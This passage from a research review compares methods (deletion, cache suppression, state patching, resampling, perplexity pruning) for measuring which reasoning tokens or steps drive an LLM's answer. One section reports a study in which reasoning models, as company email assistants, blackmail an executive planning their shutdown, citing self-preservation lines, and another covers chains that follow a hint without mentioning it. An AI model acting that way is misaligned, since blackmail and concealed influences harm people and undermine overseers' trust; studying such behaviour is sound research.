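That experiment belongs to the second half of the paper, which scores words of the prompt instead of the chain. For each prompt word, Jiang and colleagues computed the change in the average log-probability per token of the whole response, including the final answer:

Δₖ = | L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt) |

When asked about every word with a Δₖ of at least 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats over a 200-token response, the models judged 9.1–68.0% of these words irrelevant, depending on the model and the question set. Raising the threshold usually lowered the share, but it didn't reliably exclude filler. For the smaller Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the share fell from 68.0% to 29.4% at 0.5 nats per token, although only 17 words remained. For the larger Qwen model on GSM8K, it rose from 38.5% to 44.2%.

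The absolute value in the formula may inflate these shares, because a word counts as influential even if deleting it makes the response more likely. The shares therefore include large changes in either direction, not only large drops.

The judging instructions also favor the expected result, because they tell the model that numbers are almost always needed and that common words such as "the", "and" and "so" are almost always filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try a more neutral version. The results were similar when they used GPT-5.6 or a Gemini model as the judge, but that doesn't test the effect of the instructions.

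Jiang and colleagues suppressed one prompt word by zeroing its entries in the model's cache, which holds the keys and values that later tokens use to get information from earlier ones. They then had the model write its response again. Zeroing the entries leaves the text and all positions unchanged, although later prompt tokens may already contain some information from the word. On more than 90% of GSM8K questions, suppression scores picked the same word as deletion scores, so shifted positions probably don't explain the ranking.

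The table shows accuracy in percent. AQuA is the set of algebra word problems that Lanham and colleagues also used.

| Prompt word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B, AQuA | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 65.4 |
| Most influential | 44.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| Random candidate | 73.5 | 68.5 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Most influential judged needed | 71.7 | 64.3 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
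| Most influential judged irrelevant | 81.2 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 67.3 |

Suppressing the most influential word, regardless of its relevance, cut accuracy on GSM8K by 28 points in Qwen and 19 in Gemma, probably because that word was often a number in the calculation. But suppressing the most influential word among those judged irrelevant raised accuracy. Both operands and filler can therefore have high influence, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

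The gain for Gemma on GSM8K is small, partly because the model judged an influential word irrelevant on only 15.9% of the questions, compared with 92.1% for Qwen. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with random sampling on 300 questions, the gains were 5.5 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Gemma. Influence also helped to choose which of the words judged irrelevant to suppress. For Qwen on GSM8K, suppressing the most influential of them raised accuracy to 81.2%, compared with 74.5% for the least influential.

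#### Was it the verdicts or the numbers?

Jiang and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their explanation that the gap between 44.2% and 81.2% is mainly due to the model's verdicts. On any question, the model judged the most influential word either needed or irrelevant, so suppressing that word should give the same result as one of the last two rows of the table. If all three rows drew on the same words, the error rate for the most influential word couldn't exceed the sum of the other two error rates. For Qwen on GSM8K, that sum is 28.3% + 18.8% = 47.1%, but the actual error rate is 55.8%. For Gemma, the sum is 30.2% and the actual rate is 32.1%.

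The rows must therefore have drawn on different sets of words. One possible reason is a "numeric guard" that Jiang and colleagues mention when they compare versions of their method. If this guard kept numbers out of the last two rows but not out of the row for the most influential word, much of the gap would come from a simple rule against suppressing numbers. The most influential words would still often be operands, but the model's verdicts would explain less of the gap.

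#### Irrelevant to the problem, relevant to the format

The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, but some, such as "concise", "short", "think" and "answer", came from the instructions that accompany each question. Jiang and colleagues left "sentences" and "final" out of their charts for readability because these words came up so often.

A word like "concise" is irrelevant to the arithmetic, but it is an instruction about how to write. Deleting it could make a short solution much less likely even if the prompt stays grammatical, and suppressing it could raise accuracy by letting the model write more steps. The model would then be responding sensibly to its instructions, not to a spurious influence. Reporting response lengths before and after suppression would help test this.

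Reasoning chains contain similar words, such as "step" or "therefore", which may signal what kind of text comes next. Jiang and colleagues also suppressed influential words within the chain as the model wrote it, except for numbers and words judged necessary. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen's accuracy to 75.4% and Gemma's to 86.9%, smaller gains than from suppressing a prompt word. Filler within the chain therefore seems to have harmed arithmetic less than filler in the prompt, at least when identified by this method.

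### A single token that reverses the answer

The most extreme example of a seemingly irrelevant token having a large effect comes from deleting tokens in questions rather than in reasoning chains. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect from templates. They asked GPT-5.2 each question 100 times, then deleted one token at a time and asked each shortened version another 100 times.

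GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%. The phrase is only a label for one of the variables, and a person could solve the problem just as well without it. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, the model was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

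With 100 runs per version, these swings in accuracy are too large to be chance. But the corresponding drop in likelihood depends on how the software sampled the answers. If it used the model's own probabilities, 100 correct answers out of 100 imply a probability of at least about 0.97, and none out of 100 implies at most about 0.03, so the drop would be at least about 3.5 nats. If the software instead used a low sampling temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely, a small shift in the model's probability from just above 0.5 to just below it could turn 100 correct answers into none.

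Clarke and colleagues take the result as a sign that GPT-5.2 relies on superficial patterns in the wording, which it may have learned from published CLadder questions. Another of their experiments supports this: deleting the description of the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although nobody could properly derive the answer without it. If they are right, the effect of "hard" reflects a real dependence in the model and not just damage to the sentence. A deletion test would then have correctly found a token that the model needed for its answer, even though a valid derivation would not use it.

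The effect may be smaller when the model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of questions of this type correctly in its basic setting and 99.1% with a medium amount of reasoning. Clarke and colleagues probably ran the deletion test in the basic setting, since they list the two settings separately and label the test simply "gpt-5.2". A model that works through the probabilities step by step may depend much less on how the question names its variables. Repeating the deletions in the reasoning setting would test this.

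## Do masking, patching and resampling agree with deletion?

Deleting a token removes its content but also damages the text around it, and a drop in likelihood doesn't show which change caused it. One check is to remove the token's influence another way and see whether the same tokens still matter most. When Jiang and colleagues did this with the later text held fixed, two removal methods usually identified the same word. The results differ much more when the model regenerates the later text, because it can then restore what the researcher removed.

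### What each intervention changes

| Intervention | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | The text, the positions of later tokens, and every later computation | The wording of the rest of the chain |
| Zero its cached keys and values | What the model can read from the token afterwards | The text, the positions, and whatever other tokens have already taken from it |
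| Mask attention to it | The same, but the token also loses its share of attention | The text and the positions |
| Zero its internal state | The token's activations, at one layer or at all of them | The text and the positions |
| Transplant its internal state | The activations at one position in a different run | The text of both runs |
| Replace it with a plausible alternative | The token's identity | The rest of the wording, if the researcher only rescores it |
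| Regenerate from that point | The token and everything after it | The question and the chain up to that point |

Zeroing a cache entry and masking it sound alike but give different results. An attention head compares the current position with each earlier token j, which yields a match score sⱼ, and then averages the tokens' value vectors vⱼ with weights proportional to exp(sⱼ). If the researcher removes token i, the head's output becomes

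masked: Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ)

zeroed: Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ))

The extra 1 appears because a key of zero gives a match score of zero, and exp(0) = 1. The token still receives some attention but adds nothing to the output. If the other exponentials add up to 4, the head's output under zeroing is 80% of what it would be under masking.

Masking or zeroing a token leaves the sentence intact. But models never process masked or zeroed tokens in ordinary use, so the objection to unnatural text also applies to the internal states these operations produce.

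### Rescoring a fixed text or writing a new one

The largest difference between these methods is what happens after the intervention. Write B for the part of the chain before a token and F for the part after it. A deletion score uses

log P(A | Q, B, F)

where F is the text the model wrote when the token was still there. If the researcher instead puts a different token t′ in that place and lets the model continue, the probability of the answer is

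P(A | Q, B, t′) = Σ_F′ P(F′ | Q, B, t′) × P(A | Q, B, t′, F′)

The sum covers every continuation F′ that the model might write. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers sample perhaps a hundred continuations and count how often each answer appears.

In the clip chain, deleting the stated 72 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.49 nats, more than deleting any other number does. Resampling gives that token hardly any importance, because the model will almost certainly write 72 again when it continues from "48 + 24 =".

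The word "half" can show the opposite pattern. If "half as many in May" is changed to "twice as many in May" and the later text is kept fixed, the chain still contains "48/2 = 24" and ends in 72, so the answer's likelihood may barely change. If the model instead continues from the altered sentence, it may compute 96 for May and 144 in total, or it may correct the error based on the word "half" in the question.

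Deletion and resampling can give different results for the same token without either being wrong, because the deletion score measures how the model processes a finished chain, while resampling shows how the chain would have developed.

Some designs fall in between. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, replace one token and let the model rewrite only the rest of that sentence. Their "counterfactual necessity score" is

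N = λ × D_sent + (1 − λ) × D_traj

where D_sent measures how far the sentence's meaning moves, according to a separate text encoder, and D_traj is the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the old sentence and after the new one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

Computing this score requires generating much less text than a full continuation, but the score doesn't measure the effect on the final answer. Shen and colleagues also compute it only for tokens that pass an entropy threshold. Digits in arithmetic are often highly predictable, so this filter could discard calculated results before anyone tests whether they matter.

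### Does cache suppression pick the same words as deletion?

Jiang and colleagues directly compared deleting a prompt word with zeroing its cached keys and values. On GSM8K, they used each method to search for the most influential word among those the model judges irrelevant. Both versions of the search scored the same fixed response.

The two versions selected the same word on 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and on 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy after suppressing the selected words differed between the versions by only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

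Gemma's 92.0% agreement is less informative than it looks, because with deletion the procedure found a word to suppress on only 15.9% of questions, and Jiang and colleagues don't say how they counted the rest. If they counted all the rest as agreements, those questions would supply 84.1 of the 92.0 points, and the two versions would have agreed on only about half of the questions where deletion selected a word. The same worst-case calculation for Qwen still gives 89%, because deletion selected a word on 92.1% of its questions.

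For Qwen, the result is good evidence that shifted positions and broken grammar didn't determine which word ranked highest. But it doesn't cover the words of a reasoning chain, and agreement about one selected word is weak evidence of agreement about the rest of the ranking. The selection also excludes words that the model judged relevant, including most numbers, so the test covers few of the tokens used in calculations.

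Attention weights, which can be measured without any intervention, broadly agree with deletion. In Qwen-3.5-4B, pivot words, whose deletion changes the model's next word, received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention across five benchmarks, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. Suppressing the 5% of prompt tokens with the most attention lowered average accuracy in all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested, by more than 10 points in Gemma-3-27B. Like a high deletion score, high attention shows that a token has influence, but not whether it is an operand or filler.

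### Necessity and sufficiency inside the model

MIST, the method of Zhao and colleagues, leaves the text alone and changes the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer of the model adds its output. Let hᵢ stand for the residual-stream states of token i. Its necessity is

φᵢ = log P(A | Q, R) − log P(A | Q, R with hᵢ set to zero)

and its sufficiency is

ψᵢ = log P(A | Q, with hᵢ transplanted) − log P(A | Q)

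To measure sufficiency, the researcher gives the model the question without any chain and overwrites the state at the final position with token i's state from the full chain. A high value means that this one state makes the correct answer more likely.

Necessity, like the post-deletion score, measures a drop in likelihood, but it uses a different method of removal. The rest of the chain is still there, so a second copy of a number can still hide the importance of the first, and a stated answer can still get a high score. Zhao and colleagues' example seems to show the latter. In a chain that multiplies $4 by 30, necessity was concentrated on the 4, the 30 and the final $120, which the model only has to copy.

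Sufficiency measures the effect of transplanting a token's state from the full chain. That state contains information from earlier tokens as well as the token's own content, and it helps predict the next token. At the last equals sign of the clip chain, the model is about to write 72, so the state there probably favours 72. Moving that state to the final position could produce the right answer, even though an equals sign alone doesn't specify 72. This would explain why, in the $120 example, sufficiency highlighted tokens related to buying, spending, currency and equality.

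#### The gradient approximation

Computing either measure exactly takes one forward pass per token. Zhao and colleagues also worried that zeroing a token's state at every layer at once would disrupt the model too much. They therefore treat each layer l separately and approximate the effect with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer's log-likelihood changes as the state changes:

φ̂ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ∇ log P(A | Q, R) · hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

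ψ̂ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ∇ log P(A | Q) · (hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − h_final⁽ˡ⁾)

The gradient is with respect to token i's state in the first line and h_final in the second, where h_final is the state at the last position when the model reads only the question. Each formula multiplies the gradient by the change in state, which treats the log-likelihood as linear between the two states. One backward pass gives the gradients for every layer, so MIST needs only two backward passes per chain.

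The state moves far, either to zero or to another token's state, and curvature along the way causes error. Zhao and colleagues checked the approximation on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The top 30% of tokens by approximate necessity had a 72% overlap with the top 30% by exact necessity. The overlap for sufficiency was 68%, and chance would give 30% for either. The approximation is therefore usable for choosing tokens to keep, but more than a quarter of the tokens in its top 30% are not in the exact top 30%.

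MIST combines the layers by giving more weight to those whose output pushes the model towards the correct answer token. In the two models that Zhao and colleagues plotted, nearly all of this weight fell on late layers. Later tokens may already have received the relevant information from token i before those layers, and changing token i's state there can't undo that. The final score may therefore underrate tokens that affect the answer through early layers.

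#### Two rankings with almost nothing in common

Zhao and colleagues also tested sufficiency on the 100 MATH chains where keeping high-necessity tokens beat random and positional choices. Transplanting the states with the highest sufficiency recovered much of the answer's likelihood, while transplanting random states or controls of matching size did not. The amount recovered is informative, but the comparison is close to circular because sufficiency is defined as the likelihood a transplanted state recovers.

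The two rankings were almost unrelated. Their mean Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.07. The top 30% of one ranking shared 28% of its tokens with the top 30% of the other, slightly less than the 30% expected by chance. Which tokens appear to matter inside the model therefore depends on whether the test removes a state from the chain or supplies it without the chain.

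Zhao and colleagues conclude that necessity and sufficiency complement each other, and MIST puts the two on a common scale and averages them, with a weight of 0.6 on necessity. Their evidence is a training test with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. At a keep fraction of 0.5, the combined score gave 45.0% accuracy and sufficiency alone gave 37.5%. At 0.8, the combined score gave 49.6% and necessity alone gave 46.2%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the results support adding necessity to sufficiency more strongly than the reverse.

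DeYoung and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency before MIST in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for rationales, the parts of an input that supposedly explain a classifier's decision. ERASER's "comprehensiveness", which corresponds to necessity, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the researcher removes the rationale. Its "sufficiency" is the fall when only the rationale remains, so a low value is good, whereas in MIST a high value is good.

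ERASER also scores a whole set of tokens by editing the text, while MIST scores each token's state separately. A rationale that includes both mentions of 24 would be scored on their combined effect, but their separate necessity scores could both be near zero. In ERASER's terms, the MATH experiment that keeps high-necessity tokens is a sufficiency test, because it checks how well those tokens work without the others.

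#### MIST, TokenSkip and greedy pruning

On GSM8K, models trained on MIST's chains lost less accuracy than those trained on TokenSkip's, even though they shortened their output more. MIST's reductions were 21.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.4% for Mistral-7B, compared with 20.0% and 10.4% for TokenSkip. On MATH-500, TokenSkip's models shortened their output slightly more, by 10.2% and 13.8% compared with 9.3% and 10.6% for MIST's, so part of MIST's advantage there may come from longer output.

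The next table covers two broader benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The changes are relative to training on full chains, averaged over keep fractions from 0.6 to 0.9. A negative reduction means the output got longer.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy, MIST | Change in accuracy, TokenSkip | Reduction in output, MIST | Reduction in output, TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
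| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | +3.7 | +1.5 | 11.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | −2.8 | −4.3 | 20.8% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | −1.0 | −2.5 | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Zhao and colleagues cite greedy pruning and criticize it for the computation that repeated deletion requires, without including it among their nine baselines. Both methods beat TokenSkip in their own papers, but we can't use those results to rank them against each other because the training setups differ. Zhao and colleagues train each model on its own chains, while Singh and Hakkani-Tür train weaker students on a stronger model's chains.

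The methods agree about broad categories. At a keep fraction of 0.5 on GSM8K, MIST kept 75% of numbers and 66% of mathematical operators, while a ranking by surprisal kept 33% of numbers. Greedy pruning also preferentially keeps symbols, so deleting text and perturbing internal states lead to a similar preference on arithmetic, although MIST's figures are for the combined score, not necessity alone. These figures don't show whether the two methods would keep the same numbers within a chain.

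### What resampling finds

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured importance by having a model continue partial reasoning chains. The fully written chains came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The study chose ten MATH problems that this model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

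For each sentence S, they sampled 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. They discarded continuations in which T meant much the same as S. The importance of S is then

D_KL[ p(answer without S, given that T differs from S) ‖ p(answer with S) ]

This is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity between their text-encoder embeddings is below 0.8.

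They compared resampling with a forced-answer test, which stops the chain after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how much each new sentence shifts the answers. Calculations shifted the answers most in the forced-answer test. Under resampling, sentences that state a plan or express doubt and backtrack mattered most, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. Repeating the resampling test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same pattern.

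This is probably because the model would have done the calculation anyway. Once a chain contains the plan to halve 48, the next sentence will almost always contain 24. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampled calculations tended to resemble the originals, while resampled plans differed more often.

In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four digits for each 6, which would have given 20. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer of 19, and resampled accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer missed the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

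Greedy pruning tends to keep digits and operators, which is closer to the forced-answer result than to the resampling result. This is expected, because its score doesn't measure how a token changes the course of the chain. The comparison is loose, though, because sentences and tokens are different units and a planning sentence can contain numbers.

#### Masking against resampling

Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with attention masking, which keeps the text fixed. They masked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. For resampling, they measured how much more often the model wrote a given later sentence when the earlier one was present.

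The effects measured by masking and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains, but the mean Spearman correlation was only 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that masking isolates direct effects while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

Sampling noise must also lower the correlation. A frequency near one half, estimated from 100 continuations, has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 7 points. Many of the listed effects are between 6 and 25 points. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is too low for one method to replace the other on individual sentences.

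The main reason to want a substitute for resampling is the compute it takes. A chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, some of them thousands of tokens long. Resampling at every token of a 4,208-token chain would take more than 400,000 continuations, whereas scoring each deletion once takes 4,208 forward passes.

Applying the method to single tokens would create another problem. An encoder may treat "48/2 = 24" and "48/2 = 26" as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the continuations in which the number changed, which are the informative ones.

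### When the model puts the content back

Replacing a sentence doesn't keep its idea out of the chain of thought, since the model may write the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again from any point where a close match to the original sentence reappears. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed before its content stops reappearing, and they measure importance only in continuations where the content never returns.

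Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

All types of sentence looked about equally important when they were replaced once, but sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important when their content was kept out entirely. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", seem to have had little influence on the decision, since they disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a KL divergence of only about 0.001–0.003.

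The high score for plans comes partly from how the continuations were selected. Continuations that never contain a plan to blackmail anyone almost by definition don't end in blackmail. Similarly, in arithmetic, continuations that never mention 24 would mostly be those that used another method or went wrong. Selecting continuations by what they later contain is different from removing an idea and leaving everything else to chance.

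#### The case against edits the model wouldn't write

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model's other chains. For the on-policy ones, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

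Off-policy insertions changed the rate of blackmail very little, while some on-policy ones eliminated it. Blackmail chains continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5–27.6% of off-policy insertions and 11.4% of on-policy ones. They changed plan after 62.0–64.7% of off-policy insertions and 67.4% of on-policy ones, a much smaller gap. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate a sentence's influence, because the model treats them as errors and corrects or ignores them.

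The model receives only the text, so a sentence's source can matter only through its wording. A sentence sampled for a particular point probably refers to what has just been discussed, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. Part of the advantage of sampled sentences may therefore come from their more specific content.

A chain with a missing token is also off-policy text, but this affects deletion scores differently. A model that writes freely after an edit can repair the odd passage, which makes the edit's effect look too small. Deletion scoring only rescores a fixed continuation, so the model can't repair anything, and the oddity can make the drop in likelihood too large. Macar and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust deletion scores, but it doesn't imply that they are too low.

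Their work on résumé screening includes a case much like the stated 72. When Qwen3-8B wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, yet the sentence's effect under resampling was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A deletion score would probably rank such a sentence high, unless another sentence made the same point.

#### Influence spread over many sentences

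Macar and colleagues also transplanted text from one prompt to another, much as MIST transplants internal states. They gave a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions where a wrong hint changed the model's answers, they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time.

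The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, with no single sentence responsible. Removing any one sentence from such a chain might have little effect, even though the chain as a whole clearly moved the answer. This differs from redundancy, where one copy of a fact can replace another, because each sentence adds a little and the combined effect is visible only when many of them are present.

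### Which intervention fits which meaning of "needed"?

The deletion score remains the natural measure of **predictive need**, and cache suppression is a useful check on it. If a token scores high under deletion but not under suppression, the high score may be due to the damage that removing the token does to the text.

Testing **computational need** requires interventions on the intact text. Zeroing a state or masking attention shows whether the model's reading of the finished chain depends on the token, although a surviving copy can hide that dependence. Only regeneration can detect whether the token influenced the answer by shaping the text after it. When regenerating, the researcher should use a replacement the model would write and check whether the lost content reappears.

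None of these methods measures whether the argument logically requires a step. If a model always redoes a calculation, that calculation will look unimportant under resampling, even if it is essential to the argument.

Interventions on a finished model don't measure **training need** either. They can help identify tokens to remove, but only training students on the shortened chains can test that choice.

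## Is the signal more reliable for whole steps than for single tokens?

Many researchers delete whole sentences or reasoning steps instead of single tokens. This damages the text less and usually has a larger effect on the likelihood. But a step can contain both needed and unneeded tokens. Long chains also repeat their steps, so a needed step can score close to zero. The published experiments provide fairly good evidence that step scores help shorten training data, but much weaker evidence that they identify the steps an answer depends on.

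### What changes when the unit is a step

Deleting a step, like deleting a comma, makes the next token more surprising. But the token after a deleted step starts a new sentence, where several openings are usually plausible. If the model gave the deleted step's first token a probability of 0.4, the token that takes its place can have a probability of up to 0.6, so its surprisal can be as low as 0.51 nats, compared with at least 4.6 nats after deleting a very predictable comma. Deleting a step also leaves the sentences on either side grammatical.

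Deleting a larger unit can also remove several copies of a number at once. In the clip chain, deleting "48 + 24 = 72" removes both the second 24 and the stated answer. But deleting "48/2 = 24" leaves the other 24 and the stated 72, so the drop in likelihood may still be tiny.

A score for a whole step also can't show which of its words matter. The step "In April she sold 48 clips, and in May half as many" contains both quantities the solution needs and the unnecessary pronoun "she", but a step-level method has to keep or delete all of it.

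### Perplexity

Most step-level methods report perplexity instead of log-likelihood. For a text of N tokens that follows a context x,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log P(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain, and a perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

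If the scored text is an answer of m tokens, perplexity contains the same information as the likelihood drop:

log [ PPL(A | Q, R∖i) / PPL(A | Q, R) ] = dᵢ / m

Here R∖i is the chain without step i. The answer's length is the same whichever step is removed, so the two measures rank the steps in the same order.

They can differ when the scored text is the reasoning itself, because deleting a step changes the number of tokens in the average. Suppose a step has k tokens with a total surprisal of s, and deleting it raises the surprisal of the later text by u. The perplexity falls only if

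(s − u)/k > the chain's average surprisal per token

In a chain that averages 0.2 nats per token, deleting a ten-token step with a total surprisal of 3 nats lowers the perplexity as long as u is below 1. Surprising steps are therefore more likely to be deleted, as they are under the joint objective. But shortening the text no longer improves the score automatically, so it is easier to decide when to stop deleting.

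### Deleting steps by the perplexity of the reasoning

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SPIRIT, a method that scores the reasoning text by perplexity. Its version for training data resembles greedy pruning with sentences as the units. In each round, it finds the sentence whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. If that perplexity is below a first threshold, it deletes the sentence. Otherwise, a language model also merges the sentence into its neighbours, and the algorithm keeps either the deletion or the merge, whichever has the lower perplexity. It stops when even the best deletion pushes the perplexity above a second threshold.

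Deleting whole sentences can still leave gaps in the reasoning, and merging them avoids this. In one example, a sentence calculates that 40 − 4 = 36 students are present, and the next multiplies 36 by 3/4. Deleting the first sentence leaves the 36 unexplained. The merged version, "(40-4)*3/4 = 27", keeps the subtraction.

A second version of SPIRIT shortens the worked examples in a prompt. It deletes the same step from every example, has the model answer a few dozen calibration questions, and computes the perplexity of the model's output. Unlike in post-deletion likelihood, the model writes a new chain after each deletion, so a low perplexity means that the model assigned high probability to its own text, whether or not that text was correct.

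Cui and colleagues tested this version on 500 questions about converting numbers between bases. The table gives accuracy in percent after they cut the worked examples from twelve steps to six.

| Model | All 12 steps | SPIRIT, deleting | SPIRIT, merging | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 | 44.6 | 49.8 | 41.8 |
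| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 86.4 |

With merging, the average output fell from 147 to 96 tokens for Llama3.1-70B and from 157 to 109 for GPT-4o-mini. SPIRIT beat random deletion in every model, though without merging, the gap for Llama3-8B is within sampling error. The steps for GPT-4o-mini were chosen using Llama3.1-70B's perplexities, so the choice also worked for a different model.

To justify perplexity as a measure, Cui and colleagues removed random steps from worked examples and correlated the perplexity of the resulting text with accuracy. On three mathematical tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.997. The p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only about seven to ten sets of examples. If more steps were removed from some sets than from others, perplexity and accuracy may both have worsened simply because more steps were missing. The correlation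 would then be little evidence that perplexity can identify which step to delete.

#### Deleting the most important steps

Cui and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments include a test that Singh and Hakkani-Tür's lack. They deleted the steps whose removal raised perplexity least, those whose removal raised it most, or random steps, and trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version of GSM8K and of MetaMathQA, another set of mathematics problems. At similar output lengths, deleting the low-scoring steps gave the best accuracy of the three and deleting the high-scoring steps gave the worst. This is good evidence that the ranking is informative for both low-scoring and high-scoring steps, at least for training. Merging steps gave higher accuracy than deleting them.

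Rankings from a stronger model worked better. Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B learned more from chains that Llama3-8B had scored than from chains they had scored themselves. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found a similar pattern for tokens when they used Llama2-7B as the pruner. Cui and colleagues suspect that a weaker model's perplexity partly reflects fluency and the model's grasp of mathematical notation. If so, scoring sentences instead of tokens doesn't remove those influences.

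SPIRIT mostly deleted stock conclusions, sentences that repeat the question, and plans such as "Combine like terms". Deleting the plans is questionable if the aim is to find what shaped the solution, because Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences were among the most influential when the model rewrote everything after them. SPIRIT's version for training data instead keeps the later text, which already carries out the plan.

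### Deleting steps by the perplexity of the answer

In *LIMOPro*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead score each step by the answer's perplexity. Their measure, PIR (perplexity-based importance refinement), is the log ratio above, so it equals the likelihood drop per answer token.

In PIR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first divides each chain into steps. Keyword rules and Claude then sort the steps into "progressive reasoning", which moves the solution forward, and three other classes: verification, alternative methods and error correction. PIR keeps all the progressive steps and deletes only the lowest-scoring steps from the other three classes. Progressive steps made up 60–71% of the tokens in the three training sets that Xiao and colleagues used, and PIR doesn't use its scores to separate needed calculations from idle ones among those steps.

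Xiao and colleagues computed the scores with Qwen2.5-32B and fine-tuned the same model on the pruned chains. On AIME, AMC (another American mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points higher than for models trained on the full chains, and responses were 3–41% shorter. However, they used published models for the full-chain comparison instead of training their own, so small differences in training could account for part of the gain.

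A comparison on S1K, a set of 1,000 chains from a Gemini model, isolates how much the scores contribute. One control deleted steps at random from the same three classes, and another applied SPIRIT to all steps.

| Training chains | AIME accuracy (%) | AMC accuracy (%) | GPQA accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 37.9 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 6,646 | 4,172 |
| Random deletion within the three classes | 36.7 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 4,807 | 3,837 |
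| SPIRIT | 37.1 | 81.3 | 60.1 | 4,906 | 2,818 |
| PIR | 42.1 | 83.1 | 61.6 | 4,716 | 2,472 |

All three methods removed only about 4% of the training tokens. Random deletion shortened AIME responses almost as much as PIR did, so most of that reduction can't be due to the scores. The scores do seem to have improved accuracy, and they may have shortened GPQA responses. PIR's accuracy advantage over random deletion on AIME is 5.4 points, or about 13 of 240 responses, and the 240 responses cover only 30 problems. The GPQA advantage covers 198 questions but is only 3.5 points.

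The three classes also contain useful steps. When Xiao and colleagues deleted different shares of the steps in these classes from another training set, AIME accuracy peaked at 20–30% and declined when they deleted too many. The scores would not reliably separate useful checks from useless ones where the answer is already saturated.

### Tracing a path back from the answer

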